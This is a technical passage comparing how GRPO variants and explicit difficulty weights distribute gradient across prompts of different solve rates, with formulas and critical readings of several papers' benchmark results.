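| MaxRL | 1/p: **10, 2.0, 1.1** | 1 − p: **0.90, 0.50, 0.10** |
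| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.3 | (e^(1/τ) − 1)/(1 − p + p·e^(1/τ)): **7.3, 1.9, 1.1** | weight × p(1 − p): **0.66, 0.47, 0.10** |
| pass@4 | 4(1 − p)³: **2.9, 0.50, 0.004** | 4p(1 − p)⁴: **0.26, 0.13, 0.0004** |

Papers disagree about which prompts GRPO favors, and the GRPO row shows that both descriptions are accurate. Verma follows Liu and colleagues in warning that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, object that it emphasizes medium prompts most, although most of their training prompts had solve rates near 0 or 1. The first complaint is about the weight, which is lowest at p = 0.5, and the second is about the mass, which is highest there.

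Verma says that prompts with success rates near the extremes get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but doesn't distinguish between the advantage of a single response and the average across the group. In an evenly split group, every advantage has size 1. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success has an advantage of 2.65, but the average size of the eight advantages is only 0.66.

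Fixing one complaint makes the other worse. Removing the division by the standard deviation makes the weight flat, but it also lowers the mass at p = 0.9 from 60% to 36% of the mass at p = 0.5. Liao and colleagues want to raise the mass on prompts that the policy already solves more than half the time, so that partly learned skills become reliable.

No algorithm can give all solve rates both the same weight and the same mass, because with balanced masses the mass is always p(1 − p) times the weight. Dr. GRPO gives all solve rates the same weight. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the mass 1 everywhere, with weights of 11, 4 and 11 at solve rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Davis and Recht show that the objective would then be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, lies midway between Dr. GRPO and dividing by the variance.

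Switching from Dr. GRPO to GRPO can substantially change the weighting on real data. Bay and Yearick calculate the change in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. Problems with solve rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the total weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. The share for problems with solve rates between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

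Hernandez and colleagues measured shares of the gradient during training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, prompts with solve rates of at least 0.9 accounted for 36.4% of the gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the figures were 9.6% and 5.1%. The smaller shares under SoftmaxGRPO fit the formulas, but the GSM8K numbers are hard to interpret. The share for solve rates between 0.2 and 0.5 was eight times as large under SoftmaxGRPO as under GRPO, while the share for harder prompts was only about one and a half times as large. The weights alone would not produce that pattern, so the two runs probably also differed in how many prompts fell into each band.

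The size of an update is its mass multiplied by the length of the difference between the average directions of correct and wrong rollouts. That length can also vary with difficulty.

### What small groups change

At the group sizes developers commonly use, the weights vary less with difficulty than the table shows, because groups with equal rewards are most common on the hardest and easiest prompts. With groups of eight, GRPO's average weights at the three solve rates are about 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3 instead of 3.3, 2.0 and 3.3. MaxRL's weight at p = 0.1 drops from 10 to 5.2.

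Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of Big-Math problems would produce no update from a group of eight rollouts. In their simulation with groups of that size, the extreme prompts received 17.0% of the mass under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a much smaller gap than the large-group formulas predict. For a prompt with a solve rate of 0.05, GRPO needs a group of 69 rollouts for its average update to reach 95% of its large-group size.

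Small groups also distort individual advantages. For a prompt with a true solve rate of 5%, the groups of eight that contain a success have an average solve rate of 15%. A lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, but would get 4.36 if the advantage were calculated from the true solve rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this error undervalues correct answers on hard prompts and overvalues them on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it. The error comes from considering only groups that produce an update. For Dr. GRPO, it disappears from the average when groups that produce no update are counted as zeros, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G.

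### Is the standard deviation a mistake or a choice?

Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a question-level difficulty bias. They derive the gradient of the average reward and show that it allows subtracting a baseline but includes no division by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. Other reinforcement learning algorithms often normalise advantages too, but usually across a whole batch, which rescales every question by the same amount. GRPO normalises each question separately, which changes the questions' relative weights.

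The same paper also removes GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO roughly matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, and its wrong answers were much shorter. This is weak evidence about the difficulty bias, because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once and removing the length division alone would be expected to shorten wrong answers.

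The derivation is sound if the goal is to maximise the average solve rate. For other goals, the division is not necessarily an error, and several later papers treat it as a choice of objective. Davis and Recht compare the dispute to arguing over whether log loss or hinge loss is better for training a classifier. All these objectives increase with p, so a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt would maximise all of them. They see no general reason to prefer any transform to the plain average and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

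Objectives with the same maximum can differ in how fast training reaches it. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the right label. In this setting, they could also maximise the log-likelihood exactly. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL came close to the exact method as the number of samples grew.

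Bay and Yearick found a smaller difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO when they simulated 6,000 prompts with a separate parameter for each. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But GRPO's mass is at least twice Dr. GRPO's at every solve rate, so some of this gap may come from larger steps overall. The simulation also leaves out interference between prompts.

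Davis and Recht note that log p is a true likelihood only if each question has a single correct output, which weakens the case for log-likelihood. A mathematics problem with one final answer can meet this condition if the reasoning before the answer is treated as a hidden intermediate step, as Tajwar and colleagues do. The condition is harder to meet for programs and proofs, where many outputs are correct.

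Liu and colleagues object to the extra weight GRPO gives to both easy and hard prompts. Tajwar and colleagues object only to the extra weight on easy prompts, which they suspect contributes to sharpening, and consider the extra weight on hard prompts desirable. GRPO gives prompts with solve rates of 0.1 and 0.9 each 1.7 times the weight of a prompt with a solve rate of 0.5. Dr. GRPO weights all three equally. MaxRL gives the easy prompt 0.6 times the weight of the prompt with a solve rate of 0.5, and the hard prompt 5 times.

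## Where can a weight be applied, and what does each choice change?

An explicit difficulty weight combines with the weighting an algorithm already applies, so the same formula can have different effects in different algorithms. A designer has to decide how to measure difficulty, where in the calculation to apply the weight, and how steeply the weight changes with difficulty.

### Measuring difficulty

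The simplest measure of difficulty is a label fixed before training. In *RewardMap*, Feng, Tuo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about transit maps labelled easy, medium or hard. They gave the three levels weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and for route-planning questions they added 0.5 if the route required a change of lines. Fixed labels need no extra computation during training, but they stay the same as the model improves, and a map that looks hard to a person may be easy for the model.

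An offline solve rate measures how hard each problem is for the model itself. In *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an untrained model attempt each of their illustrated mathematics problems in ten rounds of 6 to 96 samples, and pooled the results. About half the problems had solve rates above 0.85 or below 0.10. The team trained first on 2,074 problems with rates between 0.10 and 0.87, then on 614 with rates between 0.084 and 0.25. So many samples give a fairly precise estimate of difficulty before training, but some of the hard problems may soon stop being hard once training begins.

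The current group's solve rate changes with the policy and requires no extra computation, because GRPO already samples and scores the group. But it is noisy, and with eight rollouts it can take only nine values. All the other methods in this section use it.

A designer could also train a separate network to predict the solve rate, much as PPO trains one to predict the expected score. This network can combine evidence from earlier steps and similar problems, but training it takes extra compute, and its predictions can lag behind changes in the policy.

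### Why a factor on the reward can cancel

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward in a group by the same positive factor w. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ both grow by the same factor, so GRPO's advantage becomes

(w·rᵢ − w·μ) / (w·σ) = (rᵢ − μ) / σ = Aᵢ

and w has no effect. If one of eight rollouts is correct and earns 3 instead of 1, the mean is 0.375, the standard deviation is 0.99, and the success still gets an advantage of +2.65. The small constant that GRPO code adds to the standard deviation leaves only a negligible trace of w.

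If a group contains only two reward values, one for correct answers and a lower one for wrong answers, the advantages don't depend on what those values are. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 therefore doesn't change the advantages, and neither does multiplying only the rewards of correct answers.

The factor doesn't cancel out if the designer applies it after the division or omits the division. The table shows how a factor of 2 affects the only success in a group of eight.

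| Where the factor enters | Advantage without the factor | Advantage with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, in GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Reward, when the algorithm only subtracts the mean | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Advantage, after GRPO's division | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| Sampling, by drawing the prompt twice as often | 2.65 | 2.65, in twice as many groups |

Multiplying a prompt's term in the loss by a positive factor has the same effect as multiplying its final advantages by that factor, unless the loss includes a KL penalty. Clipping takes the smaller of two products that both contain the advantage, so the factor scales the result without changing which product is smaller. If there is a KL penalty, multiplying the whole term scales the penalty too.

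Sampling a prompt more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight, but each extra draw also produces new rollouts. For a prompt with a solve rate of 5%, a second group of eight raises the chance of sampling at least one success from 34% to 56%, which a weight can't do. However, the policy has to generate twice as many rollouts for that prompt. Filtering is the extreme case of sampling. Chen, Liu and colleagues discarded the easiest and hardest problems, which in effect gave those problems a weight of zero.

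### What happened when researchers moved the weight

The cancellation is only partial when the weight multiplies one part of the reward. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, derived the effect while training a model to stop writing needlessly long answers. Their reward is the score for correctness minus α times a length penalty. They set α to half the group's solve rate, so that the pressure to be brief is strongest on easy problems. If correctness and length are roughly independent within a group, GRPO's division multiplies the length penalty by

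α / √(σ_c² + α²σ_ℓ²)

instead of by α. Here σ_c and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of the correctness score and the length penalty. When every rollout is correct, σ_c is zero and the expression reduces to 1/σ_ℓ, so α no longer matters. The table shows how strongly one standard deviation of the length penalty affects the advantage, assuming σ_ℓ = 0.3.

| Solve rate in the group | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
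|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended strength (α) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Strength under GRPO | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The penalty is too weak on problems of medium difficulty and twice as strong as intended on problems the policy always solves. The paper also predicts too strong a penalty on problems the policy always fails. That can happen with a fixed α, but not with the paper's formula, which sets α to zero when no rollout is correct.

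Chen, Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Weighting, standardises correctness and length separately before combining them, so α keeps its intended strength. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At every penalty strength they tried, accuracy held up better as responses became shorter during training than it did when α multiplied the penalty inside the reward. Without Advantage Weighting, their full method did so badly that they left it off the plot. They report this comparison only as plots, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

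The same arithmetic may explain why responses grew longer in *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025). Zhang and Zuo gave correct answers a reward of about 1, slightly more if they were short, and then lowered the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1. In a group with both kinds of answer, this doubles the gap between their rewards, so the bonus for brevity is about half as strong after GRPO's division. The average response to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, grew from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens. Zhang and Zuo attribute the growth to a more cautious model, but a weaker length bonus would also produce it.

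In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide by the number of correct rollouts instead of GRPO's standard deviation, which they argue cancels any difficulty signal in the reward. A factor that multiplies a prompt's rewards does cancel, at every solve rate, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards. They mistakenly attribute the cancellation to the standard deviation being about equally small for very easy and very hard prompts.

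The experiment does not test the cancellation, because its reward contains no difficulty factor. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer found so far for that problem, and 0.5 if it is longer. Changing the divisor therefore changes only the implicit weight on each prompt. With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the number of correct rollouts gives MaxRL's advantage divided by the group size, so each prompt's weight is proportional to 1/p.

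On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long with the standard deviation as with the count. The count gave higher accuracy on three of five benchmarks, but on the AIME problems accuracy was 28.8% with the count and 35.4% with the standard deviation. This is a weak result for a method meant to protect accuracy on hard problems, although the longer responses may have raised the standard deviation's score.

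It is also unclear why dividing by the count made responses shorter. The formulas seem to contradict Bian and colleagues' claim that the standard deviation gives the model no signal to be brief on easy problems. Within a group, either divisor scales the reward for being correct and the reward for being short by the same factor. Between groups, the count reduces the pressure for brevity on easy problems. In groups of 16 where half the correct answers are short, dividing by the count makes the advantage of a short correct answer over a long one fall from 0.25 when two answers are correct to 0.04 when fourteen are. With the standard deviation, it falls only from 1.9 to 1.5.

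### Does RewardMap's weight survive?

Feng and colleagues multiply the entire reward by a weight that is the same for all eight rollouts of a question. A weight applied this way is the most likely to cancel, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove it. Under the formula in their paper, the weight remains because the advantage is computed only by subtracting the group mean. A question with a weight of 2.0 (a hard map and a change of lines) therefore gets advantages twice as large as the same rewards would produce on an easy map with a direct route.

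The weight would have no effect in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Feng and colleagues used VeRL, a training library whose GRPO code does this division by default, and they do not say whether they turned it off.

Their results do not settle whether the weight cancels. With three sets of map weights, from nearly equal to widely spaced, accuracy was 26.9%, 29.1% and 29.9% on short questions and 28.5%, 30.0% and 29.0% on long ones. If the weight cancelled, these runs would differ only by chance, and differences this small could well be chance. Their comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't settle it either, because they introduced the weight at the same time as partial credit for getting details of the route right.

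### The weight functions

Most published weights are simple decreasing functions of the solve rate p. Zhang and Zuo use a logistic curve:

w(p) = A + (B − A) / (1 + exp[k(p − p₀)])

With A = 0.4, B = 1.5, k = 10 and p₀ = 0.75, the weight stays close to 1.5 for hard and medium prompts and falls steeply around a solve rate of 75%. Plyusov and colleagues use the focal form (1 − p)^γ in F-GRPO. This weight never exceeds 1, so it reduces the influence of easy prompts without increasing that of hard ones, and the updates shrink as the policy improves.

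Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, introduced a method called DGPO that uses a softmax over the batch:

λₛ = B_v · exp(−pₛ/T) / Σ exp(−p/T)

Here pₛ is the solve rate of prompt s, T is a temperature, and the sum runs over the B_v prompts whose groups contain both successes and failures. The weights average 1, so they redistribute the update among the prompts instead of shrinking it. A prompt therefore gets a larger weight when the other prompts in its batch are easier. With T = 2, the setting that worked best for Dai and colleagues, the largest weight in a batch is always less than 1.65 times the smallest.

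Chen, Liu and colleagues compared several shapes. Two of them have "exponential" in their names, but both are algebraically the same logistic curve that Zhang and Zuo use. The "steep" version has the same k and looks steeper mainly because it covers a wider range, from 0.3 to 2.2. Their other functions are

- linear: 1.5 up to p = 0.5, then a straight line down to 0.4 at p = 1
- inverse: 0.4 + 0.3 / (1 + (p − 0.8))
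- quadratic: 1.6 − 2(p − 0.1)², kept between 0.4 and 1.6

The table gives each weight at three solve rates. The softmax row shows exp(−p/2), before the batch rescales it.

| Function | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 | Ratio of 1/8 to 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (GRPO-LEAD) | 1.50 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| Focal, γ = 0.5 (F-GRPO) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| Softmax, T = 2 (DGPO) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
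| Linear | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| Inverse | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| "Steep exponential" | 2.19 | 1.85 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
| Quadratic | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The ratios between weights matter more than their absolute sizes. Most of these teams train with AdamW or a similar optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step and so largely removes any factor common to the whole gradient.

The algorithm's own normalisation also gives some solve rates more weight than others, so the total weight depends on both the normalisation and the weight function. F-GRPO, for example, keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With γ = 0.5, its combined weight on an improvement in the solve rate p is √(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to 1/√p. This is midway between Dr. GRPO's constant weight and MaxRL's 1/p.

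DGPO divides by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. With 0/1 rewards this is 2p(1 − p), twice the variance, so every prompt has the same gradient mass before the softmax weight is applied. Chen, Liu and colleagues drop the division in their default method so that their weight is the only one applied. They tested the logistic weight with the division too, and average accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

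The next table gives the combined weights for large groups and 0/1 rewards, scaled so that each row equals 1 at p = 1/2.

| Method | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no explicit weight | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| DGPO, T = 2 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Logistic weight without the division | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Division by the number correct (ExpThink) | 4.0 | 1 | 0.6 |

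DGPO's softmax gives more weight to hard prompts, but its divisor has a stronger effect and raises the weight of both the easiest and the hardest prompts. An easy prompt therefore still gets nearly twice the weight of a medium one.

GRPO-LEAD (Zhang and Zuo) multiplies positive advantages by w(p) and negative ones by w(1 − p), so successes and failures on the same prompt can get different multipliers. With one success in eight, the success gets a factor of 1.50 and the failures get 0.64. With seven successes, the successes get 0.64 and the one failure gets 1.50.

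Adding the same number to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, so only the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts matters. That gap is 4.2 in both cases. On average, GRPO-LEAD's weighting therefore favours a hard prompt no more than an equally easy one, and it balances extreme and medium prompts almost as GRPO does. If the weighting improves accuracy, the gain must come from something this average leaves out, such as clipping, the noise in individual updates or the length bonus.

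### What each level does to the optimum

A positive prompt-level weight multiplies the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same factor, so it does not change which answer scores highest.

The weight matters because prompts share parameters, so improving on one prompt can make the model worse on another. Suppose training could produce either a policy that solves an easy prompt 95% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, or a policy that solves them 85% and 15% of the time. The first policy has the higher average solve rate, 52.5% compared with 50%. If the hard prompt counts three times as much, the second policy has the higher weighted total, 1.30 compared with 1.25.

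A weight that depends on the current solve rate p has a similar effect, but it changes the objective to a curve whose slope is the combined weight. For F-GRPO with γ = 0.5, that curve is 2√p, which totals 2.58 for the first policy and 2.62 for the second. GRPO's arcsine objective is higher for the first policy, because it also gives extra weight to improvements on prompts that are nearly solved.

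If the weight multiplies the reward but not the KL penalty, a larger weight on a prompt has the same effect as a weaker penalty on that prompt. When hard prompts get larger weights, the policy can therefore move further from the reference model on them than on easy ones.

A weight on only one part of the reward can change which answer is best. In DIET, α depends only on the prompt, but it sets how much brevity counts relative to correctness. Raising α can shift the best answer from one that is slightly more likely to be correct to one that is much shorter.

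Response-level weights change the optimal policy by rewarding some correct answers more than others. Suppose a common correct proof earns 0.75 and a rare one earns 1. A policy that writes the common proof nine times out of ten earns 0.775 on average. If the rewards stay fixed, the optimal policy always writes the rare proof and earns 1. He and colleagues avoid this by ranking the proofs again for every group. If the rare proof becomes the common one, it starts to lose reward, which in principle pushes the policy toward using both. Every correct proof still earns more than any wrong one, so the weight does not favour errors when the verifier is reliable.

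A response-level weight still affects the advantages after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the weight differs between rollouts, but the division can distort the size of the effect. In a group where every answer is correct, half earning 1 and half earning 0.75, the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the lower reward were 0.99. A designer who intends only a slight preference for rare answers therefore gets a full-strength one on prompts the policy always solves.

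The effect of an action-level weight depends on whether it is based on the correct action or the action the policy chose. Some phone agents learn one step at a time from recorded tasks, with one correct action at each step. If the designer doubles the reward at steps where the correct action is typing, because typing is rare, every rollout for such a step gets the same factor. The weight is then a prompt-level weight, so it doesn't change which action is best, and it cancels under GRPO if it multiplies the whole reward.

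If the designer instead doubles the reward whenever the agent types and succeeds, the best action can change. Suppose at some step tapping leads to success 90% of the time and typing 50%. Typing then earns an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for tapping, so the optimal policy is to type, even though typing fails half the time.

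## Does giving hard problems more weight help?

Giving hard problems more weight has usually raised pass@1 by a point or two in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the success rate over many attempts by more. Simply lowering the learning rate also produces much of the gain over many attempts. The one 32-billion-parameter model in these experiments gained nothing on code and lost a lot of accuracy on mathematics.

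### GRPO-LEAD and DGPO

Both recipes combine a difficulty weight with other changes, so their headline results do not show the effect of the weight alone. Their ablations come closer to isolating that effect because they add the parts one at a time.

Zhang and Zuo started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained it further on about 9,000 mathematics problems for roughly 200 steps, with groups of eight answers per problem. The table gives pass@1 on two years of the AIME competition.

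| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 29.2 |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| The same, plus the difficulty weight | 45.8 | 32.5 |
| The same, plus a penalty for wrong answers | 47.0 | 34.5 |

The weight added 2.0 points in one year and 1.7 in the other. Each competition has only 30 problems, and with 32 answers to each, sampling alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so neither gain is strong evidence by itself. Zhang and Zuo also picked checkpoints by their score on 27 validation problems, some of them from the 2024 AIME, so the 2025 scores are the cleaner test. They give no AIME score for plain GRPO.

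Their 14-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 61.4% to 65.0% in 2024 and from 42.9% to 53.9% in 2025. But that model was also trained on worked solutions and in two further stages on harder problems, and the paper reports no ablation of the weight at that size.

Dai and colleagues independently tested the GRPO-LEAD weight by adding it alone to GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the weight raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 37.6% to 38.3%. On geometry problems with diagrams, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.4% to 58.1%. These small gains are unsurprising because, on average, GRPO-LEAD's weighting favours a hard prompt no more than one that is easy to the same degree.

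Their own method, DGPO, gained 2.2 points in the same setting, in three steps:

| Training | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.61 |
| Loss averaged only over groups with mixed results | 37.71 |
| The same, with advantages divided by the mean absolute deviation | 38.65 |
| The same, plus the difficulty weight | 39.79 |

When Dai and colleagues added the weight, scores improved on all six benchmarks. The weight accounts for 1.14 points, about half of the total gain. Their test of the temperature T, which controls how strongly the weight favours hard prompts, makes that figure harder to interpret.

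| Temperature T | Largest possible ratio between two weights | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | 1 | 38.65 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 39.27 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 39.53 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 39.79 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 39.03 |

At T = 10, the most heavily weighted prompt counts at most 11% more than the least, yet that run still shows over half of the gain. It seems more likely that two runs can differ by half a point by chance than that such a small difference in weight is enough. If so, part of the 1.14-point gain is also chance. T = 2 also appears to have been chosen using the same six benchmarks.

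The full recipe also raised scores by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three other models, by 1.0 to 2.0 points when combined with three other algorithms, and by 2.5 points on the geometry problems. None of these runs tested the weight separately from the new divisor, so they support only the recipe as a whole.

Dai and colleagues also tried making the training problems harder. They had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite each question with a distracting story, an invented technical term or an extra sub-problem, while keeping the answer the same. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 79.8% of the original questions, but only 72.0% of those with an extra sub-problem. With the same amount of DGPO training, the rewritten questions raised the average score from 39.9% to 42.2%. Using an older model to simply rephrase the questions raised it to 40.7%. Harder data therefore helped at least as much as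 the weight did, although the stronger rewriting model may explain some of the gain.

### F-GRPO and success over many attempts

Unlike those two teams, Plyusov and colleagues reported pass@k at large k, where sharpening hurts performance. They tested their weight, (1 − p)^γ, on three models with eight rollouts per prompt, using GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. In these runs, DAPO differs from GRPO by letting a token's probability rise 28% before clipping instead of 20%. CISPO caps the probability ratio but lets every token keep contributing to the gradient. They trained on 39,202 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

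| Model | Algorithm | pass@1, unweighted → weighted (%) | pass@256, unweighted → weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 37.3 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 70.3 |
| | DAPO | 39.4 → 40.5 | 69.3 → 72.5 |
| | CISPO | 39.5 → 39.5 | 73.2 → 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 39.9 → 42.7 | 71.1 → 76.0 |
| | DAPO | 45.1 → 45.3 | 76.1 → 76.4 |
| | CISPO | 45.8 → 46.0 | 75.3 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 23.0 → 23.0 | 59.9 → 63.4 |
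| | DAPO | 24.3 → 24.8 | 54.2 → 62.3 |
| | CISPO | 24.1 → 24.5 | 58.0 → 59.7 |

Pass@256 rose in all nine pairings, by 3.9 points on average, and pass@1 never fell. When the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, the weight also raised pass@256, from 74.8% to 79.4% with GRPO and from 78.5% to 85.2% with CISPO, and pass@1 rose too.

Adding the weight to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B raised average coverage from 64.1% to 70.3%, but the untrained model already scored 70.5%. On average, then, the weight prevented a loss of coverage but added none, while pass@1 rose from 10.9% to 38.6%. Weighted GRPO beat the untrained model on the 2025 AIME (52.6% against 43.7%) and trailed it on a set of olympiad problems (71.6% against 75.7%). Switching from GRPO to CISPO had a larger effect than adding the weight, raising coverage to 73.2% without any weight.

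On three tests outside mathematics, weighted GRPO averaged 63.3% at pass@256, compared with 55.9% for GRPO and 70.7% for the untrained model. Weighted GRPO's shortfall against the untrained model comes entirely from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the untrained model scores 4.2% with one attempt and 93.8% with 256. On a multiple-choice test, a model that varies its answers enough will eventually pick the right option. Without GPQA, the averages are 59.3% for the untrained model, 60.8% for GRPO and 66.4% for weighted GRPO.

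#### How much depends on the exponent

Plyusov and colleagues tried γ at 0.5, 1 and 2 in every pairing and, as far as their protocol shows, kept the value with the best pass@1 on the test benchmarks. The unweighted runs had no such choice of settings, so the clean record on pass@1 partly reflects selection. Averaging their full results over the nine pairings removes that advantage:

| γ | Solve rate with the largest gradient mass | Average change in pass@1 (points) | Average change in pass@256 (points) |
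|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −1.0 | +5.3 |

A steeper weight increases coverage but reduces single-attempt accuracy somewhat. Coverage, measured by pass@256, rose in 26 of the 27 weighted runs, while pass@1 fell in 14 of them. Fixing γ at 0.5, the value the team recommends, would have lowered pass@1 in two pairings, by 2.7 points in the worse one.

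The team's significance tests resample answers from already-trained models, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

#### A lower learning rate does much of the same work

F-GRPO also shrinks the advantages overall. With γ = 0.5, their average size falls to 68% of normal if solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Plyusov and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO at 68% of the usual learning rate. Pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 points with the weight. Pass@1 reached 37.8%, compared with 38.6% with the weight.

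This does not prove that the weight works by shortening the steps. Because the team used AdamW, the smaller advantages probably did not shorten the weighted run's steps by that much. The two changes may protect coverage in different ways. Their results also differed outside mathematics, where the lower learning rate recovered only 2.0 of the 7.4 points. Still, anyone who wants coverage on mathematics could get most of it by lowering the learning rate, without estimating difficulty, at least in the one pairing where the team ran this control.

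Using larger groups of rollouts can substitute for weighting, but it takes more compute. With eight rollouts per prompt, the weighted model matched the coverage of plain GRPO with 32, though its pass@1 was 0.6 points lower.

#### What the weight protects

The correct solutions that were least likely under the untrained model lost less probability when training used the weight. Their average log-probability per token fell by 0.46, compared with 0.68 under plain GRPO. Plyusov and colleagues also took the five least likely correct solutions to each of 97 problems. On 89 of the problems, the weighted model gave those solutions more total probability than the plain GRPO model did.

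The weight also improved results on the maze task at every group size from 4 to 128. With groups of eight and γ = 0.5, it raised pass@1 from 72.2% to 83.4% and pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0%. This task has no alternative answers to preserve, so the weight probably helps by reducing the damage that updates on already solved mazes do to performance on the others. More weighting was not always better here either, as γ = 1 reached only 76.3% pass@1 and 76.6% pass@256 with groups of eight.

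### Hard focus on code, at two sizes

Decugis and colleagues varied the focus on difficulty while leaving successes and failures balanced. In their family of weightings, both masses equal

C·p(1 − p)^α

where C keeps the peak at the same height. With α = 1 this is the plain mean-centred weighting of Dr. GRPO, which they call GRPO, and the mass peaks at a solve rate of 0.5. With α = 2 the peak moves to 0.33, and with α = 3 to 0.25.

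Two models were trained on a set of 25,000 competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B, already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, solved about 30% of the problems at the start. Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, started at about 50% after the easy problems were removed from its training set.

The best results came from weightings whose mass peaked at solve rates between 0.3 and 0.5. The next table compares α = 1 and α = 2 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and on the AIME, which neither model trained on. It also includes an asymmetric weighting where successes have a mass of p(1 − p)² and failures p²(1 − p), so successes count most on hard prompts and failures on easy ones. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@100.

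| Model and test | α = 1 (%) | α = 2 (%) | Asymmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 / 62.5 | 40.3 / 66.0 | 40.0 / 64.9 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 41.1 / 86.1 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 24.6 / 68.3 | 26.6 / 64.9 | 27.4 / 66.6 |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 / 83.7 | 61.2 / 82.9 | 62.8 / 83.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 58.4 / 94.9 | 41.2 / 91.7 | 70.3 / 93.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 46.1 / 80.0 | 27.4 / 84.6 | 58.7 / 83.3 |

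On code, weighting hard problems more heavily (α = 2) raised the 7B model's score by about three points with one attempt and slightly more with a hundred. Training took longer, with scores on an older version of LiveCodeBench levelling off after 50,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for α = 1. A method that focuses much more strongly on hard problems, rewarding a success only when the other seven rollouts fail, did worse. It scored 33.8% with one attempt and 61.1% with a hundred, though it also ignores failures, which may explain part of the deficit. A balanced version of the same objective scored 38.0% and 64.7%, between the scores for α = 1 and α = 2.

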